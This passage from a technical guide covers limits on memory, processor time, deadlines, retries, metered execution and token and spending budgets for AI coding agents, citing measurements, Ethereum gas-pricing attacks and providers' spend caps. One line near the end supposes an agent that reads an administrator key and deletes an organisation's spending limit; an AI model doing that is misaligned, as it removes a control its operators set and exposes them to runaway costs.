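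For now, the main way to set a firm limit on a task's GPU use is to give it a whole GPU or a hardware partition. NVIDIA's larger data-centre GPUs can be split into up to seven partitions, each with its own memory and computing units, and a task in one partition can't use another's. Time sharing, in which several programs take turns on the whole GPU, wastes less capacity but does not by itself limit how much device memory each program takes. A partition, like cpu.max, limits the rate of use, so limiting the total also requires a time limit. For example, a task limited to one partition for 30 minutes can use at most half a partition-hour.

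### What coding agents use

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, measured the computing resources that coding agents use. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on software engineering tasks from a public benchmark, with each task in its own container and no resource limits. The machine had 24 cores and 128 GB of memory, and they sampled usage every second. They ran 111 tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash and also ran 33 of those with Claude Haiku 4.5, for a total of 144 runs.

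| | Claude Haiku 4.5 (hosted) | GLM-4.7-Flash (on a local GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 33 | 111 |
| Average run time | 5.8 minutes | 10.8 minutes |
| Average processor use, as a share of one core | 13.2% | 7.6% |
| Average memory early in the run | 183 MB | 188 MB |
| Memory bursts above 300 MB that came during tool calls | 98.5% | 67.3% |
| Runs that repeated a test command three or more times in a row | 85% | 97% |

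Processor use was low because the agents spent 40–45% of the time waiting for the model, and much of the rest went on starting the container. Multiplying the averages gives less than one core-minute for a typical run with either model, while the repair service allows 60. Its two-core limit is still reasonable, since use sometimes peaked above 175% of one core. But lowering the total to ten core-minutes would probably interrupt few legitimate repairs of this kind, and would stop a cryptocurrency miner using two cores after five minutes instead of thirty.

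A memory limit is much harder to set. The harness used a steady 185 MB or so, but the tests and installations it started pushed usage to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two at a time. Peak usage ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB across runs. The most extreme run, on the medical imaging library pydicom, averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, or 15.4 times its average. That ratio comes from a single task, though it is often the headline figure.

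There is less evidence that usage is unpredictable. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times and got a different solution each time, in 402, 222 and 259 seconds. This 1.8-fold spread is in run time, not memory. They also found that the number of turns in the conversation was almost unrelated to peak memory, which is more useful for deciding how much memory to allow. A short repair can need as much memory as a long one if it runs the same tests.

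AgentCgroup concludes that a single limit for a whole container suits agents badly, and it presents a controller of the same name that manages resources for each tool call. The controller gives every shell command its own child group inside the task's group. Before running a command, the agent can declare whether it expects to need a lot of memory or a little, and the controller sets the child group's memory.high to match. A false declaration can't take the task past the parent group's limit. If memory runs short, small programs inside the kernel first slow the less important work and then freeze it. If a command still fails for lack of memory, the controller adds a plain-language message to the command's output so that the agent can try something smaller.

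To test the controller, Zheng and colleagues replayed three recorded memory traces at once, one with high priority and two with low. Together, the traces peaked at about 1,233 MB, but the replay had only 1,100 MB available. The kernel killed one of the three processes without the controller, while all three finished with it. The controller delayed the low-priority processes 239 times, and the high-priority process took 2.8% longer. In a second replay with 1,300 MB, the slowest 5% of the high-priority process's memory requests took at least 50 milliseconds, down from 71 without the controller.

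The test was small. It used three traces at 50 times their real speed, so a two-second burst passed in 40 milliseconds, and it had no live agent to react to delays or messages. It compared the controller only with no isolation, so the result can't show whether an ordinary memory.high limit, which needs no new kernel code, would have worked as well. The controller also depends on kernel patches that were still under review.

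### Choosing the amounts

A memory limit that is too low destroys work. A limit near pydicom's average memory use would have killed its tests repeatedly. Zheng and colleagues add that a kill also erases the agent's conversation, which can't be recovered, and that a new attempt may take a completely different path. They are right about the new attempt, but whether the conversation is lost depends on the operator's setup. Their harness ran in the same container as its tools. A harness in its own group survives when the kernel kills a test, and one that saves the conversation to disk can resume it after a restart, because every call to the model resends the whole conversation.

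A high limit wastes memory only if the operator reserves that memory for each task. With 4 GB reserved for each repair, the 128 GB machine can run 32 at once, and most of its memory will sit idle. Linux doesn't require this reservation, and it allows the limits to add up to more memory than the machine has. Suppose the operator runs 64 repairs. Their harnesses take about 12 GB, which leaves room for about 30 repairs to reach 4 GB at the same time. Zheng and colleagues found tasks near their peak less than 2% of the time, so on average only about one of the 64 would be near its peak at any moment. The risk of running out of memory is negligible as long as the peaks are independent. It is much greater if the operator starts 64 similar repairs together and they all reach their tests at once. The machine can then run out of memory even though every task is within its limit, and the kernel may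 kill one of them.

Setting memory.high below memory.max makes the choice easier. In the repair service, the kernel could slow the tools' group at 3 GB and kill processes in it only at 3.5 GB. Heo recommends memory.high as the main control, with a program outside the group watching for breaches. That program can raise both limits if the machine has memory to spare, or end the task if it doesn't. Raising the limits might have saved the pydicom run, which needed more than 3.5 GB.

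Zheng and colleagues doubt that an outside program can react in time, because noticing memory pressure and writing a new limit takes tens of milliseconds. But their measurements suggest it may have time. Even at the fastest growth they saw, about 3 GB a second, a task would need roughly 170 milliseconds to cross the last half gigabyte, and memory.high would slow it down. An operator who can't rely on such a program needs a wider gap.

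The client's 30 minutes keep running while a process is slowed, so a test suite stuck just above memory.high can spend the rest of its time reclaiming memory and never finish.

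## Setting deadlines and metering execution

A time limit can count elapsed time, which passes whatever the program does, or processor time, which passes only while a core works on the task. A process that sleeps for 30 minutes uses 30 minutes of elapsed time but almost no processor time, so RLIMIT_CPU, which limits processor time, would not stop it. A process that keeps 24 cores busy uses 24 core-minutes of processor time every minute. Without the two-core limit in cpu.max, it would use up the repair service's 60 core-minutes in two and a half minutes of elapsed time.

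A service therefore needs both limits. Rivet's *Resource Limits*, the documentation for a runtime that hosts agents, lists separate settings for them. Its example caps JavaScript at 30 seconds of processor time. Another setting puts a deadline on operations that may be stuck waiting, such as a write to a process that has stopped reading.

### Who should hold the clock

The 30-minute clock has to run outside the agent's control. The operator can run it in the program that accepted the client's request and started the harness, because that program has the start time and can kill the control group that contains the harness and the tools. A clock in the harness would be less reliable. It would stop if the harness crashed, and a harness stuck waiting for a reply may never check it. The program should use a monotonic clock, which only counts forward, because a correction to the machine's date and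 time could otherwise lengthen or shorten the limit.

### What a timeout has to stop

Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* defines a timeout as the longest time a client waits for a request to complete. Such a timeout limits only the wait, so the work may continue after it expires. To put a hard limit on the work, the operator has to stop everything the request started.

Enforcing a deadline on the operator's own machine means stopping the first process and all its descendants, which the operator can do by killing the whole control group. On another machine, the operator depends on the server to stop the work. gRPC, a widely used system for calling programs over a network, cancels a call on the server when the client's deadline passes, but gRPC's *Deadlines* makes the server's application responsible for stopping any activity it started for that call. The library generally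 can't interrupt the application's code, so gRPC's *Cancellation* tells developers of long-running calls to check regularly whether the client has cancelled. Code that checks every five seconds can overrun the deadline by five seconds, and without any checks it runs until it finishes.

Many other protocols have no message for cancelling a single request, so the client can only drop the connection. According to the documentation of grpclib, a Python implementation of gRPC, the server will then most likely go on computing a result that nobody needs.

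Sometimes the operator can't tell whether the work has stopped. If a virtual machine in Rivet's runtime fails to close its database before the shutdown deadline, for example, the runtime reports a timeout instead of a clean stop and quarantines the machine. The quarantined machine counts towards the limit on active machines until the supervising process restarts, even if its measured use falls to zero.

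Amazon warns that some timeouts leave out the time needed to look up a server's address or set up an encrypted connection, so a call can last longer than its setting suggests. The server may also have finished the job even though the call timed out, because only the reply was lost. Retrying a request to rent a machine could then rent a second one. Amazon recommends designing such operations so that repeating them has no further effect.

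### Passing one deadline down

Every sub-task should inherit the deadline of the original request, which is the moment by which all the work must finish. If each sub-task instead starts a fresh timeout, which is a length of time, the total can grow with each one. In an example from Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, server A sets a deadline 30 seconds away and takes seven seconds before calling server B, which has 23 seconds left. B takes four seconds before calling server C, which has 19 left.

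Google also describes what happens without this rule. A gives B ten seconds, B takes eight to get started, and B then calls C with a fixed timeout of 20 seconds. C picks up the request five seconds later with 15 seconds left on its own timer, but A's deadline passed three seconds earlier, so any work C does is wasted.

gRPC sends the time remaining rather than the deadline itself, because the clocks on two machines may disagree. It passes deadlines on by default in Java and Go, but developers using C++ have to switch this on. gRPC also sets no deadline unless the client does, so a client can wait indefinitely.

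Suppose the repair service's main agent starts a sub-agent after 18 minutes and reserves one minute to assemble the patch. The sub-agent gets 11 minutes. If it runs the tests four minutes later, they get at most seven minutes, even if the harness normally allows ten. The harness should also check the remaining time before each step, so that it doesn't start a five-minute test suite with three minutes left.

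Single calls still need shorter timeouts, or one stuck call can use up the whole task's time. Amazon chooses how many calls it will accept timing out wrongly, such as one in 1,000, and sets the timeout at the duration that 99.9% of calls stay under. Google illustrates the harm of a long timeout with a service that has 1,000 threads and receives 1,000 requests a second, 5% of which suddenly stop completing. With a 100-second deadline, the stuck requests would need 5,000 threads, so about 80% of all requests fail.

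### How retries multiply

Suppose a model call has a 60-second timeout, and three layers of software each make up to three attempts: the library that sends the request, the harness that calls the library, and the program that runs the sub-agent. If the provider stops responding, the library tries three times and reports a failure. The harness then calls the library twice more, and the outer program repeats the whole sequence twice more. The library can therefore send 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests, which take 27 minutes if they run one after another, plus any pauses between attempts.

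With *a* attempts at each of *L* layers and a timeout of *t*, the longest wait is *aᴸt*. None of the three settings looks dangerous on its own. But "three retries" normally means four attempts, not three, which with three layers and a one-minute timeout raises the number of attempts from 27 to 64 and the longest wait to 64 minutes, more than twice what the client allows. Google uses the same figure of 64 in its warning about overloaded databases, and Amazon calculates that three tries at each of five layers would multiply the load by 243.

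For operations that use few resources, Amazon usually retries at only one layer, which would cut the 27 minutes to three. The repair service should retry at the lowest layer, because repeating one call wastes less than repeating a sub-agent's whole task. Google also suggests limiting the number of retries for each process, such as to 60 a minute, after which failed requests are not retried.

A shared deadline caps the total time, however many layers there are. If the task has three minutes left, all the attempts must fit into those three minutes. The deadline does not cap the number of attempts, since 27 calls that fail immediately can happen within seconds.

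### Counting work instead of time

A limit on elapsed time can give different results for the same program. A test suite that takes nine minutes on an idle machine may exceed a ten-minute limit on a busy one. To avoid this, a runtime can count the operations the program executes and stop it after a fixed number.

Wasmtime meters execution for WebAssembly, a portable instruction format for programs that run inside another program, the host. The host gives the program "fuel", and Wasmtime deducts from it as instructions run. In the example in Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution*, the program calculates larger and larger Fibonacci numbers, with 10,000 units of fuel for each, until one calculation runs out. The same program with the same fuel always stops at the same point, unless something else changes its behavior.

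According to the documentation of Crabbox, a project that uses this meter, Wasmtime works out the fuel charge before it translates the program into instructions for a particular processor, so neither the processor's model nor the load on the machine affects the count. Inputs such as clock readings, random numbers and network responses can still change the path a program takes and the amount of fuel it uses. When the inputs are the same, an operator can reproduce a stop exactly, or test a limit on one machine and rely on it on another.

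Epoch interruption, Wasmtime's alternative to fuel, limits programs by elapsed time. The host increases a counter at intervals, for instance once a second, and the program stops when the counter reaches a set deadline. This slows programs by around 10%, and fuel slows them more. However, the same program may stop early in one run and finish in the next. Fuel is therefore better when two runs must have the same outcome, while epochs can stop an endless loop with less overhead. With either method, the host can end the program or pause it and decide whether to let it continue.

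Ethereum, a blockchain network whose computers run the same programs and must agree on the results, limits programs by counting work instead of time. Under a time limit, a program might finish on a fast computer and time out on a slow one. Each instruction has a price in "gas", and a program stops if it exceeds its gas limit. Whoever sent the transaction pays even if the program fails. Perez and Livshits's *Broken Metre* (2020) works through a program that multiplies two numbers and stores the answer. Three instructions that supply numbers cost 3 gas each, the multiplication costs 5 and the storage costs 20,000. With the fixed charge of 21,000 for any transaction, the total is 41,014 gas.

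### Checking a program before it runs

For some programs, a checker can bound the work in advance, so they don't need a counter while they run. Linux checks eBPF programs this way before loading them, because they run inside the kernel, where an endless loop could hang the machine. Users load these programs, and one example is the small program that stops a control group from using the GPUs.

According to *SafeBPF* (2024), the check rejects programs that contain unbounded loops or exceed 4,096 instructions (one million for privileged users). It then simulates the program's execution to look for unsafe operations. This simulation covers at most one million instructions, according to the kernel documentation in *bpf design QA*, and the check rejects any program it can't finish analyzing within that limit.

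A program that passes the check runs with no metering overhead, but the check also rejects some harmless programs. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) reports safe programs on which the standard check explored impossible paths until it reached its limit of one million instructions. An improved version recognised the impossible paths at once and approved the same programs after checking ten instructions.

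*Safe and Efficient Remote Application Code Execution on Disaggregated NVM Storage* (2020) points out that a program proven to end may still take a very long time. Three nested loops of 10,000 rounds each end only after a trillion rounds, or about 17 minutes at a billion rounds a second. A useful check therefore has to bound the number of steps. Converting steps into seconds also takes a model of the processor, as in the worst-case timing analysis of the seL4 kernel. Ordinary test suites are far too large and varied for such checks, so the repair service can use the checks only for small programs that the operator writes.

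### When the prices are wrong

A limit on counted work controls real resource use only if the count for each operation matches the resources it uses. In 2016, attackers exploited an Ethereum instruction that counted as 20 gas, Ethereum's unit of work, even though it made computers search their disks. Ethereum raised the count to 700 gas.

Perez and Livshits looked for such errors systematically. They modified a client, the software that each computer in the network runs, to record time and memory, and replayed two and a half months of transactions from 2018. Division used as much gas as multiplication but took about five times as long. In a separate sample of 100,000 blocks (batches of transactions), gas had a correlation of 0.907 with newly allocated storage, where 1 is a perfect match, but only 0.507 with execution time. The paper describes the second figure as very little correlation,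 which is an exaggeration, but 0.507 is still poor for a meter meant to limit time. Gas prices also didn't depend on whether data was already in memory. In a test of 100 generated programs, the programs ran 24 to 33 times faster when it was.

Perez and Livshits then used a genetic algorithm to find programs that ran for as long as possible per unit of gas. It started with random programs weighted towards slow instructions, then repeatedly recombined and altered them to find slower ones. By generation 243, a block using 9.9 million gas took 93 seconds to run, compared with half a second at that machine's typical speed of 20 million gas a second. The network produced a new block about every 13 seconds, so a computer processing such blocks would have fallen steadily behind, even though every program stayed within its gas limit.

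The attack was reported in October 2019. Ethereum raised some prices that December, but Swende and Szilagyi (2021), in *Dodging a bullet*, call the increase "nowhere near sufficient". Developers next considered a penalty for each lookup that found no data, but abandoned the idea because the computer had to do the lookup before it could apply the penalty. A program with too little gas left to cover the penalty would already have used the disk without paying. Any meter that charges after the work is done has the same problem.

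Two changes reduced the danger. In April 2021, Ethereum raised the price of reading an account or storage entry for the first time in a transaction, while later reads of the same item stayed cheap. Geth, the most widely used client, had meanwhile added snapshots, flat copies of the data that replace a search through many layers with a direct lookup. Swende and Szilagyi give these times for an attack using 25 million gas:

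| | Without snapshots | With snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2021 prices | 14.3 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| After the April 2021 prices | About 3.1 seconds | About 0.3 seconds |

The faster software helped more than the new prices did, and together they reduced the impact about 50-fold.

Those prices are now out of date because Ethereum's stored data has grown and takes longer to read. Silva, Ng and Dietrichs (2025) propose new ones in *EIP-8038*. They time each operation on every client, generally take the slowest result, and convert it at 75 million gas a second, so an operation that takes 40 microseconds costs 3,000 gas. The charge for changing a stored value would rise from 2,800 gas to 10,000.

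Correcting a price can break programs that relied on the old one. *EIP-8037/EIP-8038 Glamsterdam* (Van der Wijden, 2026) reported in November that testers had found several such projects and that developers had delayed the upgrade. *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the new prices will take effect unchanged on a test network in mid-December. Most of the affected programs only need a higher gas limit, according to *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (Ethereum Foundation, 2026). An operator who meters work also has to revisit limits when prices change, because the same limit then allows a different amount of work.

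*EVM Workloads in the Wild* (2026) argues that even with accurate prices, a single gas figure lets programs overuse some resources and leave others idle whenever the mix of work changes. It recommends metering resources separately, as the repair service already does with its limits on memory, processor use and tokens.

### Model calls over a network

When the repair agent calls its hosted model, the harness sends a prompt and executes almost no instructions while it waits, so its processor time barely rises and a fuel counter would record very little. The model runs on the provider's GPUs, where the operator's counters can't measure the computation. Checking the harness's code in advance also can't bound what the provider's machines do with a request.

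The operator's clock keeps running during a call, so a deadline can end the wait. It ends the computation only if the provider's server detects the cancellation and stops generating. Unless the provider guarantees this, the operator should count a timed-out call as fully used. Retries can then use up the token budget before the time runs out. The twentieth call of a repair takes in 43,000 tokens, so 27 attempts at it could use 1,161,000 input tokens alone, more than the whole task is allowed.

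## Capping tokens, calls and spending

The operator of the repair service can't measure the provider's GPUs, but can cap the number of tokens the provider's server generates per response. This cap is exact, but it doesn't limit the cost of a repair, because a repair makes many calls and most of its tokens are input.

### Why an output cap is exact

A language model generates one token at a time. The server runs the model on the text so far, picks a token and adds it to the text, repeating until the model produces an end-of-response marker or the number of new tokens reaches the cap. The server checks the count before each step, so the output never exceeds the cap. The counter is ordinary code outside the model and meets Schneider's conditions for a monitor.

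A token cap can cut off a response in the middle of an edit or a tool call, so the harness has to check that the response is complete before acting on it. Some requests also need a high cap. For example, OpenAI rejects caps below 20,000 tokens on requests that ask its server to compact a long conversation.

Reasoning models made output caps harder to interpret because they generate text that customers pay for but may never see. Anthropic bills reasoning as output even when it doesn't return the reasoning text. OpenAI renamed its setting from `max_tokens` to `max_completion_tokens` for this reason. Atty explained on the company's behalf in *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?* that `max_tokens` used to mean both the number of tokens generated and the number returned. These numbers were no longer the same with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which could have broken programs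 that assumed they were.

Current token caps limit reasoning and final output together. OpenAI's guide, quoted in the forum thread *Limiting maximum number of reasoning tokens*, describes `max_output_tokens` this way, and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* counts reasoning towards `max_tokens`. Because these caps don't reserve any tokens for the answer, a model can use the whole cap on reasoning and return no answer, and the customer still pays for the tokens. Anthropic lets developers set a separate reasoning budget of at least 1,024 tokens, but describes it as a target rather than a strict cap.

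Switching models can also change how much of the cap goes to reasoning. Amazon Web Services' *Adaptive thinking* warns that Claude Sonnet 5 reasons by default on requests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered without reasoning. The same request then costs more, and a cap that used to leave enough room for the answer may now cut it off.

An output cap does not limit input. In the earlier example, a cap of 2,000 tokens per response would limit the output of the thirty calls to 60,000 tokens, but the calls would still take in 1,020,000 tokens. Apart from the context window, only the harness limits input, for example by shortening the test logs it adds to the prompt. The cap also does not limit the number of calls, because the server applies it to each request separately.

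A token budget also doesn't determine how much a service spends, because input and output tokens have different prices. The examples from here on use $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, the repair service's million tokens cost $3 if they are all input and $15 if they are all output.

### How tokens relate to computation

A common estimate is that a model performs two arithmetic operations, one multiplication and one addition, per active parameter per token. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and the active ones are those it uses for a given token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with 30 billion active parameters would perform 2 × 30 billion × 1 million operations, or 6 × 10¹⁶, for a million tokens.

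The estimate is too low for long contexts because it leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. In a standard design, a layer of width *d* has about 12*d*² parameters, which take 24*d*² operations per token. Attention to *n* earlier tokens adds about 4*nd* operations, or *n*/(6*d*) times the estimate. With *d* = 8,000, the true figure is twice the estimate at 48,000 tokens and about 2.3 times the estimate by the thirtieth call of the repair, which takes in 63,000 tokens. Some newer designs restrict attention to avoid much of this growth.

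Token counts can also overstate the work, because a provider may reuse stored computation. If it reuses its work on all the text that the thirty calls repeat, the computation that uses the model's parameters is about one sixteenth of what the token count suggests. The limits in Anthropic's *Rate limits* account for this by default, counting only input that the server has not already stored. A customer with a limit of two million input tokens a minute can send ten million if 80% of them come from storage.

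The number of operations also doesn't determine how long a GPU is busy. A server can process the tokens of a prompt together but has to generate output tokens one after another, which uses the hardware less efficiently. An operator who rents a model often can't estimate the number of operations, because many providers don't publish the number of active parameters. A token budget is therefore a reasonable way to compare repairs that use the same model, but a million tokens take far more computation on a large model than on a small one.

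### When to check the budget

The simplest check is to count model calls and stop after a fixed number. How tightly this limits tokens depends on how large each call can be. With a context window of 200,000 tokens, thirty calls could use six million tokens, six times the repair service's budget.

A harness or gateway can instead add up the cost after each call and refuse the next call once the total passes the budget. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway that does this for a company's developers. Before each request, the gateway looks up the developer's spending so far in a database. After each response, it reads the token counts and adds the estimated cost. Because the check covers only past spending, a developer who is one cent under the limit can still send a request that costs a dollar.

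Several of the gateway's rules cover cases where the cost is unknown. If it can't find a model's price, it charges $5 and $25 per million tokens, so that no model is free. If a developer cancels a response early and the final token count never arrives, the gateway charges for the text already sent, at about four characters per token. Cancelling therefore doesn't get around the limit, although the estimate presumably misses any hidden reasoning. If the database doesn't answer within two seconds, the gateway lets the request through. Administrators can reverse this default, and an operator who needs a hard limit should do so.

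The third method is to reserve the most a call could cost before sending it. Suppose the next call of a repair has 40,000 input tokens and an output cap of 8,000:

| Step | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve the maximum | 40,000 tokens, $0.12 | 8,000 tokens, $0.12 | $0.24 |
| Settle the actual cost | 40,000 tokens, $0.12 | 2,000 tokens, $0.03 | $0.15 |
| Return the difference | – | 6,000 tokens, $0.09 | $0.09 |

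If only $0.20 remains, the harness refuses the call, even though it would have cost $0.15. The actual cost can't be known in advance, but the harness can lower the output cap and try again. After $0.12 for input, the remaining $0.08 pays for 5,333 output tokens, so the same call fits the budget with a cap of 5,300 and would have finished.

The repair service can reserve tokens in the same way. Its harness would then refuse to send the twenty-ninth call of a repair, because the prompt alone is larger than the 48,000 tokens left.

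### A comparison of the three methods

In *Token Budgets*, Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, compared five existing tools with his own, which reserves the cost of each call in advance. Three of the five, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, are toolkits for building agents, and he used them to limit the number of steps. The other two track cost after each call. One is LiteLLM, a gateway, and the other is a small function, modelled on AgentGuard, that runs inside the harness. Each tool had to keep spending within $0.0054 for an agent that kept retrying after an error. He ran ten trials with each of three models. The table gives average spending as a percentage of the limit.

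| Tool | What it checks | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Steps, at most 20 | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI | Steps, at most 5 | 80% | 1,395% | No run finished |
| AutoGen | Turns, at most 4 | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| AgentGuard-style function | Cost after each call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM | Cost after each call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Khan's tool | Maximum cost before each call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

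The step counters counted steps as designed, but this did not reliably limit spending. With the same setting, CrewAI spent less than the limit on one model and almost 14 times the limit on another. With Llama, it never reached its step limit, because the model kept writing malformed tool calls and CrewAI stopped after its own retries. Khan included the counters because developers use them to control costs, and his results are good evidence that they shouldn't.

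Both tools that checked cost after each call let one excess call through and refused the next. The percentage overshoot depends on the cost of a call relative to the limit, which was about half a cent here. With a $4 limit and calls that cost at most $0.24, one excess call would exceed the limit by at most 6%.

Khan's tool stayed within the half-cent limit in every run, but on Claude it did so by refusing every call. The maximum cost of the first call exceeded the limit, so the agent did nothing. Tests with such a small limit give little evidence about whether an agent can still work when calls require a reservation. At $0.02 with Claude Sonnet 4, the five other tools exceeded the limit in all 30 of their runs, and Khan's tool exceeded it in none of its 30. He had set the model to give nearly the same output every time, so 30 runs are hardly more evidence than one. Another 160 runs on two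 models, with varied output, are better evidence. None exceeded the limit, and the tool refused no call it should have allowed.

The results depend at least as much on the cost estimate as on the timing of the check. A Python simulation of Khan's method also reserved budget before each call, but it used a cruder estimate and reached 168% of the limit on Claude and 153% on Llama. In a separate single-agent test, a four-line Python counter with the good estimate stayed within the limit in all 30 runs. Khan's tool is written in Rust, whose compiler can reject programs that copy a budget or use it twice, but that protection matters only when agents share a budget.

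This is one author's test of his own tool, and its tasks were all retry loops, which are a small part of what agents do. Spending also varied greatly with the set-up. In another series of runs with no limit enforced, the same Claude model finished on its own after spending 66% of the half-cent limit. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but the ranking follows from how each method works and would probably hold elsewhere.

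### The bound and its assumptions

Khan also gives a proof that reservation keeps spending within a budget. Let *B* be the budget, *cᵢ* the cost of call *i*, and *rᵢ* the amount reserved for it. If every *cᵢ* ≤ *rᵢ*, and the harness refuses any call that would take the sum of reservations above *B*, then

Σ*cᵢ* ≤ Σ*rᵢ* ≤ *B*.

If the harness returns the unused part of each reservation, the original reservations can add up to more than the budget. With a budget of $1, it can make six of the calls in the earlier example, one after another, although their reservations total $1.44. The harness therefore tracks the cost of finished calls plus the reservations of calls still running. It starts a call only if adding *rᵢ* keeps this sum at or below *B*. When the call finishes, the harness replaces *rᵢ* with the actual cost *cᵢ*, which is no larger, so the sum never exceeds *B*. If a call fails and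 its cost is unknown, the harness keeps the whole reservation.

The arithmetic is simple, and whether the bound holds in practice depends on four assumptions about the provider.

**The input estimate is meant never to be too low.** Khan's tool counts bytes instead of tokens. Each token of ordinary text covers at least one byte, so the byte count can't be lower than the token count. But a provider may add text after the request arrives, for instance when it expands tool descriptions, so the tool doubles the byte count for Anthropic's models. Without the doubling, the largest shortfall Khan measured was 1.88-fold, for nested tool descriptions, so the safety margin is small. A provider could also invalidate the estimate without notice by changing how it divides text into tokens.

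**The provider respects the output cap.** Khan leaves reasoning models out of his bound because, he says, providers bill for hidden reasoning beyond the cap. This isn't true in general, since the caps that OpenAI and Anthropic now document include reasoning, but it can be true of particular models and settings. Anthropic notes an exception for models that reason between tool calls, where the reasoning budget spans a whole turn and can exceed `max_tokens`. An operator who uses that setting shouldn't assume that `max_tokens` is the most a turn can use. The safe course is to exclude other providers' reasoning models from the guarantee until the documentation and a test bill both confirm that the cap covers reasoning.

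**Usage reports are truthful.** The harness returns money according to the token counts in the provider's response, so a count that is too low returns too much. Khan cites four reports from users of one agent toolkit in which these counts were missing or wrong. He then simulated the effect with 1,000 sessions for each degree of under-reporting, based on recorded calls and a budget of $0.02:

| Reported usage | Sessions over budget | Average excess |
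|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 of 1,000 | 0% |
| Half the true amount | 666 of 1,000 | 13.9% |
| One fifth | 1,000 of 1,000 | 137.9% |
| One tenth | 1,000 of 1,000 | 354.4% |

The harness can't detect any of this from the responses. Checking the provider's actual bill every three calls reduced the excess in the one-fifth case from 138% to 22.9%, but bills rarely arrive that quickly. If the operator never returns the unused part of a reservation, the budget holds regardless of what the provider reports, but the agent gets much less work done with it.

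A harness's spending cap can fail if the provider raises its prices during a task or charges more for some requests than for others. Anthropic charges a higher rate for Claude Haiku 5.5 when a prompt exceeds a certain length, so a harness that reserves money at the ordinary rate would reserve too little for the largest calls. Bills can also be wrong. According to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*, a pricing error in August 2025 led Google to charge developers for image tokens that its model had never generated, which no counter in the harness could have prevented.

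Reservation also ties up money that calls don't end up using. By default, Khan's tool reserves four to six times the actual cost, partly because a token of English text is about four bytes long and partly because most responses end well before the output cap. Adapting the estimate to earlier calls reduced the typical reservation to 2.1 times the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens beforehand brought it close to the actual cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. Over 30 calls, this takes up less than one of the repair's 30 minutes, which seems acceptable for a much tighter reservation.

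For an agent that makes one call at a time, a large reservation matters only near the end of the budget, because the harness returns the unused part after each call. In a test with a $0.05 limit, Khan's tool spent $0.0404 completing 22 of 40 small tasks and refused the rest. It left only about a fifth of the budget unspent, even though its reservations averaged 5.6 times the actual cost. Large reservations are more of a problem when calls run at the same time, because each call holds its own. With $0.90 left, the harness could start only three of the earlier example's calls at once, although six would have cost $0.90 in total.

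### Limits on the provider's account

A limit on the account also covers calls that bypass the harness. As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and AWS all offer monthly spending limits that stop work, as well as alerts that don't stop it.

| Provider | What one limit covers | What happens at the limit | Stated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An organisation or a project | Requests fail | "Not instantaneous" |
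| Anthropic | An organisation or a workspace | Requests fail | None given |
| Google Cloud | One service in one project | New requests fail, running ones finish | Minutes for AI services |
| AWS | One project | All the project's resources stop | None given |

The delay matters because spending can continue while the provider adds up usage from many servers, which it has to do before it can refuse a request. OpenAI expects the extra spending to be small. Google's figure of minutes comes from *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026), which announced the caps as a public preview in July. Google gets this speed by estimating costs from list prices, without discounts. Actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear in billing reports, so an operator who watches only those reports could learn of a runaway agent a day late. Google bills any excess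 as usual and advises customers to set the cap slightly below the amount they can afford.

The provider's rate limits determine how much a delay can cost. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, a customer can send Claude Sonnet 5.5 two million new input tokens a minute and receive 400,000 output tokens. At the example prices, that costs $12 a minute, so a ten-minute delay would cost $120, plus the cost of any stored input. At that rate, the customer would reach the tier's $500 monthly cap in about 42 minutes. Lowering a project's rate limit therefore reduces how far it can overshoot its spending limit.

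Anthropic sets a monthly cap for every standard tier, up to $200,000 on the highest, and customers can set lower limits. Large customers with negotiated terms have no cap unless they arrange one. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* describes similar caps for each tier, which apply to a whole billing account. These caps stop work by default, but they are far too high to protect most customers from a single faulty program.

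Some of the limits have gaps that are easy to miss:

- An Anthropic limit on an organisation's default workspace may not count or stop hosted agent sessions, or some use of its coding agent. The organisation's own limit covers both.
- If someone lifts a Google Cloud cap after it has taken effect, it won't apply again that month unless they also raise the amount. Moving a project to another billing account deletes its caps.
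- A single request with an administrator's key deletes an organisation's hard limit at OpenAI, as OpenAI's *Spend Limit* shows. An agent that can read that key can remove the limit.

The harness also has to distinguish a tier's cap from a temporary rate limit. When a customer reaches the cap, Anthropic returns the same type of error as for a rate limit, but doesn't specify how long to wait. Retries will fail until the next month begins or Anthropic raises the cap. A harness that mistakes the cap for a rate limit may keep retrying until the repair's 30 minutes run out.

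AWS introduced its project limits in September 2026, at first for a limited number of customers. AWS designed its earlier add-on tool to send an email at 80% of a budget and act at 90%, but the tool left some resources running. The new limit stops everything in the project, and AWS permanently deletes the project's data if the customer does nothing for 90 days.

AWS also offers optional controls that act earlier, based on a forecast of when a project will reach its limit. AWS can block new resources about seven days before that date, pause idle ones at about five days, and stop the most expensive ones at about four days. Stopping resources can do lasting damage, because for some custom AI models AWS can end the charges only by deleting both the capacity reserved for the model and the trained model itself, which the customer would then have to train again. The forecasts also work better for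 gradual growth than for sudden failures, since an agent that spends a month's budget in an hour will probably reach the limit before any forecast can help.

### Whether hard limits should be the default

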